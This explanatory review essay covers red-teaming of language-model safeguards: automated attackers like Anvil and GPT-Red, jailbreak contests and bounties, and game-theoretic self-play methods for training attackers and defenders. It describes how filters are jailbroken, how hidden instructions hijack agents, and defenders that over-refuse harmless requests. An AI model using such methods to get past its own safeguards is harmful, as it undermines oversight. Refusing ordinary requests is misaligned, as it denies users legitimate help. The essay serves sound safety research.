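Anthropic also used Anvil to improve a filter that stops users from extracting the hidden reasoning a model writes before it answers. In one test, human experts sent about 102,200 requests before they got their first substantial leak, while Anvil sent 435. The worst leaks each found were about equally severe. The table shows the results as Anthropic improved the filter. For Anvil, it gives the number of requests needed before half of its sessions produced a substantial leak.

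| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks that got through | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success rate in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Success rate in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The success rate of the stored attacks fell by a factor of almost 80, but Anvil needed only about three times as many requests as before. A blue team that looked only at the stored attacks would have thought the problem almost solved. The results from real traffic are encouraging because they show that the improvement extended beyond the laboratory. But Anthropic made other changes to its defences in the same period, so it can't credit the whole improvement to Anvil.

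The same caution applies to an earlier result in the safeguards report. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from the bounty programme by date, made variations on the earlier half and retrained the filters on them. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, and creating the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes. The retraining didn't use the later prompts, but attackers had written them against the old filter and had no chance to respond to the new one. The retrained filter also wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of difficult but harmless biology questions, up from 17.9%.

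*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (June 2026), an outside test, also found that adaptive attacks worked better than fixed ones. It used 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack, and a panel of three judge models checked every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises for a request almost always failed, and most of the successes came from attackers that kept adjusting to the model's responses.

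To shorten testing against Anvil, Anthropic assembled 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Running them takes three hours, compared with about a day for the full search, and ranks different versions of a filter in the same order. A blue team could use such a set to compare several patches, then run the full search only on the version it plans to release.

Anvil's success depends heavily on the model inside it, and it generally gets through more often with a stronger version of Claude. A good result against Anvil can therefore go out of date within months, because attackers will get stronger models too. The attacking model's own safeguards, when Anthropic left them on, blocked 97% of the red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request. Outside researchers who only have the public version of the model would therefore struggle to repeat the test.

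*GPT-Red* (2026) describes another attacker that beats people, this one trained through self-play. It attacked AI agents that read web pages, emails or other outside material in which someone might hide instructions. The researchers took scenarios from a public contest, removed the attacks that people had written, and had GPT-Red write new ones. It had a higher average attack success rate than the human red-teamers, and also beat GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model that the researchers had simply instructed to attack. They rightly add that this does not make GPT-Red better than people in general. The comparison used one set of scenarios and one kind of attack. People still find some kinds of attack that Anvil misses. By late 2026, though, a developer that tests a filter only with human red-teamers is probably missing severe hazards that a machine could find within days.

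### Public contests and industry practice

The company Gray Swan runs public contests in its Arena, where anyone can try to break AI models for prizes. A 2025 contest tested 22 AI agents in 44 scenarios, each with policies the agent was supposed to follow. Zou and colleagues report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) that participants made 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 60,000 succeeded.

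Only about one attack in thirty succeeded, but nearly all the agents broke most of their policies within 10 to 100 attempts. The two figures are consistent. If each attempt had an independent one-in-thirty chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. Reporting the success rate per attempt would therefore make the agents look safe, while reporting it per determined attacker would make them look hopeless.

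Contests attract people with unusual ideas whom an organiser would not have known to invite, but they also let players choose what to attack. If a contest pays for the number of breaks, most players will go for the easiest targets, and scenarios that few people tried may look safer than they are. The bounty programme for Constitutional Classifiers had a similar problem, with more than 30 reports answering its easiest question and only four answering its hardest. Different questions would have produced quite different results. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

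*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team tests the company's products. The team decides where to look by considering what a product can do and who might be harmed, then looks for attacks that would cause that harm. Simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. The team uses software to test more widely, but relies on people to judge cases that need specialist knowledge or an understanding of another culture.

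OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, divides red teaming into four parts in its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025). The red team examines the model, the guardrails and other parts around it, the infrastructure they run on, and the behaviour of the whole system while people are using it. A team that follows the guide is less likely to test only the model and neglect the systems the model can access.

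### Is red teaming security theatre?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), by Feffer and colleagues, compares real exercises and the research literature. It finds that red teams differed in what they were testing, who took part and what happened to the results, and that the purpose was often vague. Feffer and colleagues accept that red teaming can be useful, but argue that offering it as the answer to every possible risk verges on security theatre, which is protection that reassures people without making them much safer.

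Sharma and colleagues address much of this criticism in their tests of Constitutional Classifiers. They state which result they were looking for, how they would recognise it, how much they paid testers and how long the testers tried. They also report the over-blocking and the flaws in their grader. The drawback of such a precise purpose is that readers can easily mistake "no universal jailbreak" for "no jailbreak", when testers did extract some harmful information.

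Precise reports can also be impossible to compare. Sharma and colleagues mainly report hours and questions answered, Cunningham and colleagues report finds per thousand queries, and Anthropic's results for Anvil mix severity, requests and elapsed hours. Readers can't tell from these figures whether the filters of 2026 are twice as good as those of 2024 or ten times as good. Anthropic acknowledged when it proposed its severity scale for jailbreaks that there is no agreed framework for describing their severity. Developers in 2026 publish many more numbers than they did when Feffer and colleagues were writing, but the complaint about missing standards still holds.

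Another objection is that "red teaming" has come to mean typing clever prompts. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, raised it in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* (Ji, 2023). In cybersecurity, a red team may attack anything an organisation depends on, including its staff and its buildings. A policymaker who requires "red teaming" and expects the cybersecurity kind may get a much narrower test.

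Prompts deserve a lot of attention because anyone with an account can type one, but some serious failures come from ordinary software flaws. During the bounty programme, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The filter had flagged the harmful answers correctly, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) through after each flag. Microsoft's red team found a security flaw in a video-processing product, caused by an outdated component.

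According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. A red team could have attacked the public product for all eleven months without noticing, because the filters were working there. Finding the gap required checking which conversations the filters covered.

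Red-teaming practice has broadened since CSET raised the objection. OWASP's guide covers the whole system, and *GPT-Red* includes a test in which the attacker tries to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios that were not part of its training. Anvil's cybersecurity test is broad in that it has the guarded model carry out whole attacks instead of just answering questions, but its strict definition leaves out attackers who combine several models.

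The third common criticism is that developers choose and pay the people who test their systems. For the bounty programme, Anthropic selected applicants partly for their "demonstrated ethical judgment". This was sensible because testers would be trying to extract information about weapons, but it excluded the kind of person the filters are supposed to stop. Some people had the opposite complaint about the public week, that testers were not being paid. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all AI jailbreaks* quotes a Twitter user who accused the company of having the community "do your work for you with no reward". Anthropic announced prizes on the third day and eventually paid the four winners $55,000.

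Developer funding is less of a problem than it sounds if testers are paid for finding failures. Testers in the bounty programme earned nothing for reporting that the filters were safe. Anthropic also published the universal jailbreak from the public week, though it had commercial reasons to prefer a clean result. The bounty still has to be high enough. In its safeguards report, Anthropic gives a top bounty of $26,000, or $520 an hour for a jailbreak that takes 50 hours to find. It acknowledges that the programme would lose much of its value if jailbreaks were worth more than that to someone else, and says it watches for black markets.

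The developer's control over the scoring is harder to defend. Anthropic, whose filters were being tested, decided which of the four winning methods were universal and which of the experts' 11 breaches counted. Both decisions look reasonable, but in both cases the stricter reading made the filters look better. Outsiders now do more of the testing than they did in 2024. British and American government red-teamers have found vulnerabilities in the filters before and after release, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, and independent groups publish their own studies. Few of them can match Anvil without an attacking model with its safeguards off, and giving one to everybody who asks would be risky. Developers could instead keep running and paying for the attacks, while an outside referee defines success beforehand and checks the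 records afterwards.

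## Do the two sides settle, or go round in circles?

The two teams can play many rounds without making progress. The blue team may fix a new hazard by weakening a rule that prevented an earlier hazard, and the red team can then reuse the earlier attack. Game theory, the mathematics of choosing well against an opponent who is also choosing, explains when this happens and suggests several remedies.

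### Three frauds and two checks

Suppose a charity gives emergency grants to people who can't pay their rent. A cheat can use a false identity, forge the rent bill, or claim twice for the same month. The charity can stop these frauds by checking identity papers, ringing the landlord and searching past claims. But each check also turns away 5% of honest applicants, for example because the landlord doesn't answer. The charity is willing to turn away at most 10% of honest applicants. If the checks go wrong independently, two of them turn away 9.75% and three turn away 14.3%, so the charity can use only two.

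A *best response* is the strategy that does best against what the other side is doing now. If the charity checks identities and calls landlords to confirm bills, the red team's best response is to claim twice. The blue team responds by searching past claims, and drops the identity check to stay within its limit of two checks. The red team then uses a false identity. The blue team brings back the identity check and drops the call to the landlord, so the red team forges a bill. The blue team then replaces the search of past claims with the call, which returns it to its original rules. Each change stops the latest attack, but the cycle can repeat for ever. Dropping a different check wouldn't help, because any two checks leave one fraud open. The tax game by Hemberg and colleagues kept going in a similar way when every audit sheet had to ignore one feature.

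The charity can do better by drawing two of the three checks at random for each application. If all three pairs are equally likely, any fraud succeeds one time in three. The charity can publish these odds, as long as it keeps each draw secret. No other odds would do better. Each draw leaves out one check, so at least one of the three must be left out a third of the time or more, and the red team would choose the fraud that check would have caught.

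If the red team also picks its fraud at random, the two sides are at a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. *Exploitability* measures how far they are from one:

exploitability = (red's best possible score − red's current score) + (blue's best possible score − blue's current score),

where each best possible score assumes that the other side stays put. Let red score 1 for a successful fraud and blue lose the same amount. Just after a patch, the red team scores 0 and could score 1 by switching fraud. Just after it switches, the blue team could gain 1 by patching. Exploitability therefore stays at 1 all the way round the cycle, while the attack success rate swings between 0% and 100%. With random checks and random frauds, exploitability is 0, although a third of the frauds still succeed.

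Randomising suits decisions about whom or what to inspect, such as which tax returns to audit. It is not a practical way for a legislature to decide which safety laws to enforce.

The charity also has to choose its checks before it knows which fraud an applicant is attempting, whereas a chatbot reads a message before answering it. *MAGIC* (2026), which trains an attacking and a defending model against each other, therefore uses a stricter concept, *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which the defender must have a best response to every possible attack, including attacks that the current attacker never uses. A defender that could do this would not need to randomise. A blue team that writes rules in advance is more like the charity.

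### What if the blue team can only add rules?

The cycle disappears if the blue team may never remove a rule. The charity would keep all three checks, and none of the three frauds would work again. If the list of attacks is finite, the number that still work can only fall, so the game must end.

Three checks already turn away a larger share of honest applicants than the charity's limit allows, and twenty such checks would turn away 64%. Huang and colleagues saw few false positives in their guardrail game, where rules could only be added, but the game lasted only four rounds.

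A similar problem appears when developers train a model on attacks instead of writing rules. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) note that earlier defences of this kind refused more harmless prompts as the training attacks became more intense. Their own defender refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but it refused more harmless requests that involved fiction or role-play. Its score on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50. A blue team that tested only ordinary requests would have missed most of the problem.

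### Playing against the past

If rules have to come and go, the simplest remedy is to keep every past opponent and test each new version against all of them. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) describes an early form from evolutionary computing, where programs improve through random variation and selection. In the 1997 *Hall of Fame* method, the best player of each generation enters an archive, and later players face the archive as well as their current rivals. Testing takes longer as the archive grows, unless someone prunes it.

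In the charity's game, the archive would contain all three frauds after three rounds. Every pair of checks would then stop two of the three, so the blue team would see that swapping checks stops no more frauds, but it would not learn from the archive that it should randomise.

In *fictitious play*, each side chooses the best response to the average of its opponent's past moves. The blue team checks for the two most common frauds, and the red team commits the fraud that the blue team has most often left unchecked. The individual moves still go round in circles, but the averages settle, with the blue team leaving out each check about a third of the time. The charity can then use those averages as the odds for choosing its checks. The same method finds an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies.

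The *double oracle* method solves a series of smaller games. Each side starts with one strategy. Each step finds the equilibrium of the game limited to the strategies listed so far, and each side then searches all its possible strategies for a better response to the other side's mix. The method stops when neither side can improve. The table shows the method applied to the charity.

| Step | Pairs of checks on blue's list | Frauds on red's list | Attack success at equilibrium | What joins the lists next |
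|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity and bill | Double claim | 100% | Bill and past claims |
| 2 | The same, plus bill and past claims | Double claim | 0% | False identity |
| 3 | The same two pairs | Double claim, false identity | 50% | Identity and past claims |
| 4 | All three pairs | Double claim, false identity | 0% | Forged bill |
| 5 | All three pairs | All three frauds | 33% | Nothing |

At steps 2 and 4, the blue team stops every fraud the red team has found, but each time the next fraud gets through. If the organisers had ended the game at either step, they could have reported a perfect defence.

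The charity's game needed every strategy on both lists. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that rock-paper-scissors does too. Larger games often need only a small fraction of their strategies. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) write in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that tens or hundreds of steps are usually enough, even in games with far too many positions to list.

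Zhang and Sandholm also prove that the method can be extremely slow. In one of their games, two players each pick a number, and the player with the higher number wins one point, or two if it is higher by exactly one. If the highest number listed so far is 7, the best response is never more than 8, so the lists climb one number at a time. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick the highest number allowed. With 20 binary digits, that number is over a million, even though the rules of the game fit in a sentence. A red team that scored most by narrowly beating the current rules might progress just as slowly.

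Lanctot and colleagues extended the double oracle method to strategies that a program has to learn. In their method, *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), each new player is a neural network that trains by trial and error against a mixture of earlier opponents. The researchers play all the versions against each other, use the results to choose a new mixture, and repeat.

Several older methods are special cases of PSRO that differ only in the mixture of opponents a player trains against. Training against only the latest opponent produces the chase that sent the charity round in circles. Training against an equal mixture of all past opponents is fictitious play, and training against an equilibrium mixture is the double oracle method. Lanctot and colleagues warn that a player trained only against the equilibrium mixture may do badly against opponents outside it, so they give every earlier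 opponent at least a small chance of appearing.

In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes each new strategy as a program that people can read. This could help in a game about written rules, where the blue team needs patches it can inspect.

### What the guarantees require

The double oracle method always stops, because each step adds a new strategy and there are only finitely many. It stops at an equilibrium because each side's search finds a true best response. In practice, attacks in natural language meet neither condition. Limiting message length makes the number of messages finite, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word parts still allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ messages 100 items long.

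Testers also have practically no way to confirm that an attack is a best response, because they would have to show that no other wording would do better. The human attacks on Anthropic's biosecurity filters were clearly not best responses, since Anvil later found more severe attacks, and Anvil's may not be best responses either.

The guarantee fails if even one player's responses are approximate. In *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026), the attacker's search is exact, but the other side relies on learning. The researchers can't say how far the learned responses are from the best ones, so they call their result an "empirical equilibrium". They stop when the value of the game stops improving, which may mean that the players have reached an equilibrium or just that the learning method can't find the next improvement.

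Proofs about language models tend to describe idealised players. Paulus and colleagues show that their game has exactly one Nash equilibrium if the model can set its answer to each prompt separately. In practice, training on one prompt also changes the answers to others. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* proves a safety result for a defender at equilibrium but notes that an exact equilibrium is difficult to reach.

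### The Red Teaming Game

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the Red Teaming Game, an early attempt to get close to equilibrium with language models. The paper starts from a known problem with training a red team against a blue team that never changes. In one such case, 54.7% of the red team's prompts were about stealing and 23.1% were about killing, because the red team had found prompts that worked and its training gave it no incentive to find others.

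Ma and colleagues used a form of PSRO with a growing population of models on each side. In each iteration, they trained a new red model against a mixture of the earlier blue models, did the same for blue, and then calculated new mixtures. Each conversation had three exchanges, and another model scored how harmful the answers were. The red team's reward also included a bonus for attacks that differed from its earlier ones. All the models were small, with about 3 billion parameters.

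Exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8, in units of the harm score, over 15 iterations. The attack success rate fell from 52% to 1% on the opening prompts, which people had written. The rate ended at about 10% in the later exchanges, where the red model wrote its own messages.

The most convincing result comes from swapping opponents. A blue model trained against a fixed red model had an average harm score of −9.65 against it, where anything below zero is safe. The same blue model scored +7.43 against the game's red team, so its good result had depended on facing the opponent it trained with.

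The claim to have reached an approximate equilibrium is weaker. Exploitability depends on each side's true best response, but researchers can measure it only against the strongest opponent they can train. A better opponent might gain more, so the true exploitability could be well above 0.8. The convergence proof also assumes that every new model is a best response, apart from the effect of the variety bonus, and that this bonus shrinks to zero.

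Ma and colleagues expected a changing opponent to make the red team more varied. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tested a newer pair of models over 12 rounds, rewarding the attacker only for success, and found that a changing opponent wasn't enough. By the end of each of three runs, the spread in meaning among the attacks on any one goal had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its original level. In two of the runs it had first grown to 1.41 and 1.66 times that level, so a shorter experiment could have suggested the opposite. This makes it more likely that the bonus produced much of the variety in the Red Teaming Game.

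Tava's two sides had not settled either. The attacker's typical success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% in its first three updates to about 40% in its last three, and training ended partly for budget reasons.

*CoDeL* (2026) trains defences against instructions hidden in the material that AI agents read, and compares training both sides with training only one. With both sides learning, the attack success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. With the attacks fixed, it fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and eventually reached zero. With the defender fixed, it rose from 27.3% to 66.2%. The zero is probably the least informative result, because the defender could already block every attack in the fixed set and had little left to learn from them.

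### Is there one best strategy?

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied a long arms race in Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. In each round, they used a language model to evolve a new program that could beat all the earlier ones. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who must keep running to stay in place.

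A program that evolved against a single human-written opponent beat or tied with only 27.9% of human-written programs on average. With more rounds, the programs did better against human-written opponents they had never faced. The researchers also counted cycles, in which program A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and found 77% fewer when each new program faced up to ten earlier ones instead of just the latest. This is good evidence for keeping old opponents in the pool.

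The researchers ran the process 96 times from different starting programs. Over the rounds, the programs from different runs behaved more and more alike, although their code stayed different. This suggests some pressure towards one general strategy, but the pressure is weak and shows up only as an average over many runs. The trend implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Within a run, some of the apparent settling is automatic, because each new program makes up a smaller share of the opponents.

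Core War is also much simpler than most games about safety rules. Both sides have the same moves available, the simulator determines who wins, and there are no harmless cases that a defender must let through.

*Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (Raj and Deb, 2026) proposes a similar arms race between jailbreakers and defenders, using a method from military simulations. Every attacker would play every defender, so none could do well just by beating one rival. The two populations would take turns evolving. Defenders would get separate scores for blocking harmful answers and avoiding false refusals, so the blue team could choose among several compromises between the two.

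This is a proposal without experiments, and the computation it needs could be a serious obstacle. With 100 players on each side, one generation takes 10,000 matches, and each match needs a language model instead of a fast simulation. Raj and Deb say it is an open question whether the method would still converge with larger populations or become unstable.

### How arms races fail

Researchers in evolutionary computing have studied these problems for decades as *co-evolution*, in which two populations evolve in response to each other. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) notes that a lasting arms race is only one possible outcome and that earlier experiments had shown no evidence of long-term overall progress. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) applies the field's names for the usual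 failures to attackers and defenders of computer networks.

The charity's problem is *cycling*, which is most likely when no strategy beats all the others. It also happens among male side-blotched lizards, which come in three types, each of which does well against one of the others and badly against the third. A player can also *overspecialise*, learning to beat some opponents while neglecting the rest, as the Core War programs did when they had only one opponent.

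*Forgetting* happens when a player loses the ability to beat an old opponent because nothing tests that ability any more. The risk is particularly high when researchers keep retraining a language model, since new training can overwrite what the model learned before. *DARWIN* (2026) therefore doesn't retrain its attacker. Instead, it keeps a list of attack strategies, adds new ones that work and removes redundant ones.

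*Disengagement* happens when one side gets so far ahead that neither can learn from the contest. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge demonstrate it with two populations of 25 strings, with 100 binary digits in each string. A string does well if it contains more ones than its rivals. When random changes are equally favourable to both populations, both reach 100 ones. When the changes favour one population, it can pull ahead until all its members beat all their rivals. All members of a population then have the same score, so selection can't favour the better strings, and both populations drift.

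Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, found something similar in a game where an attacker sends units towards four defenders. An attacker trained against learning defenders attacked from both sides at once in 94.0% of games. One trained against defenders that moved at random did so in only 13.7%, compared with 10.3% for an attacker that acted at random. The attacker trained against random defenders hardly learned any tactics because it could win without them. A red team that practises on a very weak rule set may likewise learn only crude attacks.

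One remedy is to reward attackers most when they win about half the time. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge describe a family of such scores. For an attacker that wins a share *x* of its contests, the most extreme version is

score = 4*x* − 4*x*².

An attacker scores 1 if it wins half its contests and 0 if it always wins. This scoring keeps the contest close enough for both sides to learn. But in a safety test, an attack that always works is the most important finding, so the organisers should report it to the blue team even if it scores 0 in training.

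### Does the attacker's uncertainty fall every round?

Huang and colleagues give a different reason to expect steady progress. They argue that the red team learns something about the defence in every round, so its uncertainty about the best attack never increases. They measure this uncertainty by *entropy*, which is 0 bits when the best attack is certain and 1 bit when two attacks are equally likely to be the best.

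Evidence reduces entropy on average, as long as the thing being tested stays the same, but a single surprising result can increase it. Suppose a red team is 90% sure that a guardrail only looks for banned words, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it judges the meaning of a message. Its entropy is 0.47 bits. It then sends a harmful message without any banned words. A word filter would block such a message 10% of the time, and a filter that judges meaning would block it 90% of the time. If the guardrail blocks it, the two explanations become equally likely and entropy rises to 1 bit. The red team sees only one result, but averaged over both possible results, entropy falls to 0.26 bits.

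A bigger problem is that the defence changes every round. After a successful double claim, the charity's red team knows which check is missing, so its entropy is 0. The charity then starts searching past claims and drops one of the other two checks. If the red team can't tell which, its entropy rises to 1 bit. The claim about entropy could hold on average for something that stays fixed throughout the game, such as the blue team's habits when it writes patches, but it does not hold in general for the best attack on the latest rules.

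The programs in the game by Huang and colleagues also kept no memory between rounds. The researchers argue that the patched system acts as the programs' memory, because it rules out attacks that used to work. But ruling out an attack doesn't show which of the others will succeed. If the red team was almost certain that one attack was best, a patch against that attack may leave it with a dozen equally plausible alternatives.

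Huang and colleagues accept that a formal Nash equilibrium is "theoretically elusive" for natural language, but say that their game moves towards a "practical equilibrium" as attacks require more resources. This increase shows that the guardrail became harder to beat, but not that the two sides were settling, and the defence success rate was still rising when the game ended.

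## If the game settles, is the final rule set any good?

Even if the two sides reach an equilibrium, the resulting rule set may be bad. The 2025 paper on Self-RedTeam, a self-play method for training safer language models, proved that a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt safely. A year later, another group showed that a defender that refuses every prompt can also be at equilibrium.

### The promise

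*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, which introduced Self-RedTeam, describes a zero-sum game. The attacker sends a prompt, the defender answers, and a reward model scores the answer. An unsafe answer scores −1 for the defender. A safe answer scores between 0 and 1, depending on its quality, and a plain refusal scores 0.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the two sides are at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, but one prompt still gets an unsafe answer. The attacker could send that prompt every time and give the defender a score of −1. Since the attacker can't gain by changing, it must already be doing that well, so the defender's score is already −1. But the defender could get 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by changing, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

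This argument assumes that a given prompt always gets the same answer. Language models usually choose their answers partly at random, in which case the argument shows only that the defender's average score on each prompt is at least 0. Suppose one prompt gets a helpful answer scoring 0.5 in 70% of cases and a dangerous answer scoring −1 in the other 30%. The average is 0.05. An attacker that can hold the defender to 0 with other prompts will never send this one, so the defender has no reason to fix it.

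### Refusing everything

The proof relies on the defender always being able to score 0 by refusing. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) consider a defender that refuses every prompt. It scores 0 whatever the attacker sends, so the attacker has no reason to change. The defender could gain by answering only if the attacker sent a prompt with a safe answer worth more than 0. Some prompts, such as a question about how to poison a neighbour, have no such answer, because nothing safe gives the user what they want. If the attacker sends only prompts like this, neither side can gain by changing, so the game is at an equilibrium.

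An ideal defender, by contrast, gives the most helpful safe answer to every prompt. The attacker does best by sending only requests like the one about the neighbour, because any other prompt would earn the defender points. The ideal defender refuses them all and scores 0. The two defenders behave differently only on harmless prompts, which an attacker playing to win never sends.

With these payoffs, an attacker at equilibrium has to be this harsh. If it sent even a few harmless prompts, a defender that refused everything could gain by answering them. The gain might be small, though. La Malfa and colleagues prove that if the attacker changes a share δ of its prompts, the defender's best possible average score changes by at most 2δ. Replacing 5% of the harsh prompts with harmless ones would therefore raise that score by at most 0.1, so the defender would have little incentive to stop refusing.

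Written rules can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a school has two drafts of its laboratory rules. One lets pupils do supervised experiments with goggles and weak acids, and the other forbids them to touch anything. The red team proposes only experiments that would injure someone. Both drafts forbid all of these, so both get a perfect score and neither needs a patch. The second draft is stable but useless for teaching chemistry. Somebody would have to try an ordinary lesson under each draft to see the difference, but a red team that earns points only for injuries has no reason to do that.

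The Self-RedTeam researchers trained their models on a different game from the one in their proof. The attacker had to rewrite requests that the researchers supplied, half of them harmless, and earned points for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless. The defender lost points for refusing a harmless request. If safety and correct refusal are worth one point each, a defender that refuses everything scores 2 on a harmful request and 0 on a harmless one, for an average of 1, while an ideal defender averages 2. The objection therefore undermines the proof more than the method. But the proof does not apply directly to the training game, because refusing always scores 0 in the proof's game and does not in this one.

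Over-blocking still appeared in practice. The researchers started from a model without safety training and tested it on WildJailbreak, a published collection of jailbreaks and harmless requests that resemble them. One version of Self-RedTeam cut the attack success rate from 99.1% to 6.2%, but the share of harmless lookalikes that the model answered fell from 99.2% to 47.0%. Their main version let the model reason privately before it acted and also trained it on ordinary conversation. With that version, the attack success rate was 24.0%, and the model answered 80.6% of the harmless lookalikes. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also rewards the defender for helping with harmless requests, to stop it from refusing everything.

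*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the Self-RedTeam paper, proposes ranking the two aims instead of adding them together. Its method first rules out every defender that ever fails, then chooses the remaining one that is most helpful in its worst harmless case. A school could do the same with its drafts. But a defender may not have enough information to tell a harmless case from a harmful one, and then it has to refuse both. If that happens often enough, the best defender left may again be one that refuses everything.

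The defenders they trained were far from foolproof. Training Google's Gemma 4 cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 42.1% to 36.2% but raised the share of harmless requests refused from 0.1% to 10.6%. The tradeoff was better with a newer Qwen model, where attack success fell from 15.4% to 7.3% and refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.4% to 6.7%.

### One model on both sides

*The Attacker in the Mirror* has a second objection, which concerns the use of a single model for both roles. Self-RedTeam trains one set of weights to write the attacks and the answers. After each batch of exchanges, training adjusts the weights once for the defender and once for the attacker. If *r* is the defender's score, the two adjustments add up to

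average of *r* × [∇ log *p*(answer given attack) − ∇ log *p*(attack)],

where *p* is the probability that the model produces a piece of text, and ∇ stands for the change in the weights that would raise it fastest.

If the defender resists an attack, *r* is positive, and the model becomes more likely to give that answer and less likely to write that attack. This alone doesn't lead it to a stronger attack. If the attack succeeds, *r* is negative, and the model becomes less likely to give the unsafe answer and more likely to write the attack that produced it. The same weights have to learn both to exploit a weakness and to remove it, and the two changes can partly cancel. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the model ends up consistent with itself, writing attacks that put little pressure on its own defence.

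The formula shows that the two roles can interfere, but not by how much. The interference could be small if a large model writes attacks and answers prompts with largely separate parts of its weights. The Self-RedTeam researchers saw some interference in one of eight saved versions, where the attacker had begun refusing to write attacks, though less than 10% of the time. They welcomed this as an emergent safety feature, which is reasonable for a model that people will use, but it makes the model less useful for red-teaming. Sharing weights did not stop the attacker from exploring, however. The shared model's attacks were 21.8% more varied, by a measure of meaning, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender.

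This argument is about weights and doesn't directly apply to people who play both sides, as ARC's researchers do. They may well overlook the same things in both roles, but practice at finding flaws shouldn't make them worse at fixing flaws.

### Keeping the two sides apart

La Malfa and colleagues freeze the original model and train two *adapters*, small sets of extra weights. One adapter learns to attack and the other to defend, so adjusting one doesn't change the other. They tried this on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and each configuration added 0.9% to 3.3% to the model's size. Some training runs collapsed, and the model produced only exclamation marks.

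To compare attackers, they took 100 harmful requests and had each method's attacker play against the other method's defender. With the 3-billion and 7-billion models, the adapter attackers succeeded 17% and 18% of the time, and the Self-RedTeam attackers 6% both times. This could mean that the adapter attackers were stronger or that the Self-RedTeam defenders were weaker. Attacks on the original model compare the attackers more directly, because both face the same opponent. The adapter attackers also did better there, succeeding 35% and 24% of the time, compared with 18% and 9%. Part of the gap for the smallest model arose because the Self-RedTeam attacker often failed to write a usable attack.

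The adapters helped the defence less as the models grew. The adapter defender beat Self-RedTeam on all five measures of attack success with 3 billion parameters, but lost on four of them with 14 billion. Either the interference matters less in larger models, or small adapters can't change a larger model enough.

*MAGIC* uses two complete models instead. Its subgame-perfect equilibrium requires the defender to respond as well as possible even to prompts the attacker never sends. This rules out the prompt that gets a dangerous answer 30% of the time, because the defender would do better by always giving the helpful answer. It also rules out refusing everything, provided a helpful answer to a harmless prompt scores more than a refusal. If the score measured only safety, refusing everything would still meet the requirement.

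MAGIC acknowledges that nobody can compute such an equilibrium exactly for a language model. It trains the defender for a while with the attacker frozen, then trains the attacker with the defender frozen. The defender therefore practises only on prompts the attacker sends, and the training doesn't directly check how it handles other prompts.

In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues also use two separate models, along with non-zero-sum scoring and a judge that compares answers in pairs. A defender that refused everything would lose every comparison with a helpful answer to a harmless request, so training would push it to change.

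All three teams tested their methods with Qwen2.5-7B on WildJailbreak and ran Self-RedTeam for comparison. The original model answered at least 99% of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in each team's tests.

| Method | Attack success, original model | Attack success, Self-RedTeam | Attack success, new method | Harmless answered, Self-RedTeam | Harmless answered, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
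| Separate adapters | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| MAGIC | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| AdvGame | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 98.4% | 94.4% |

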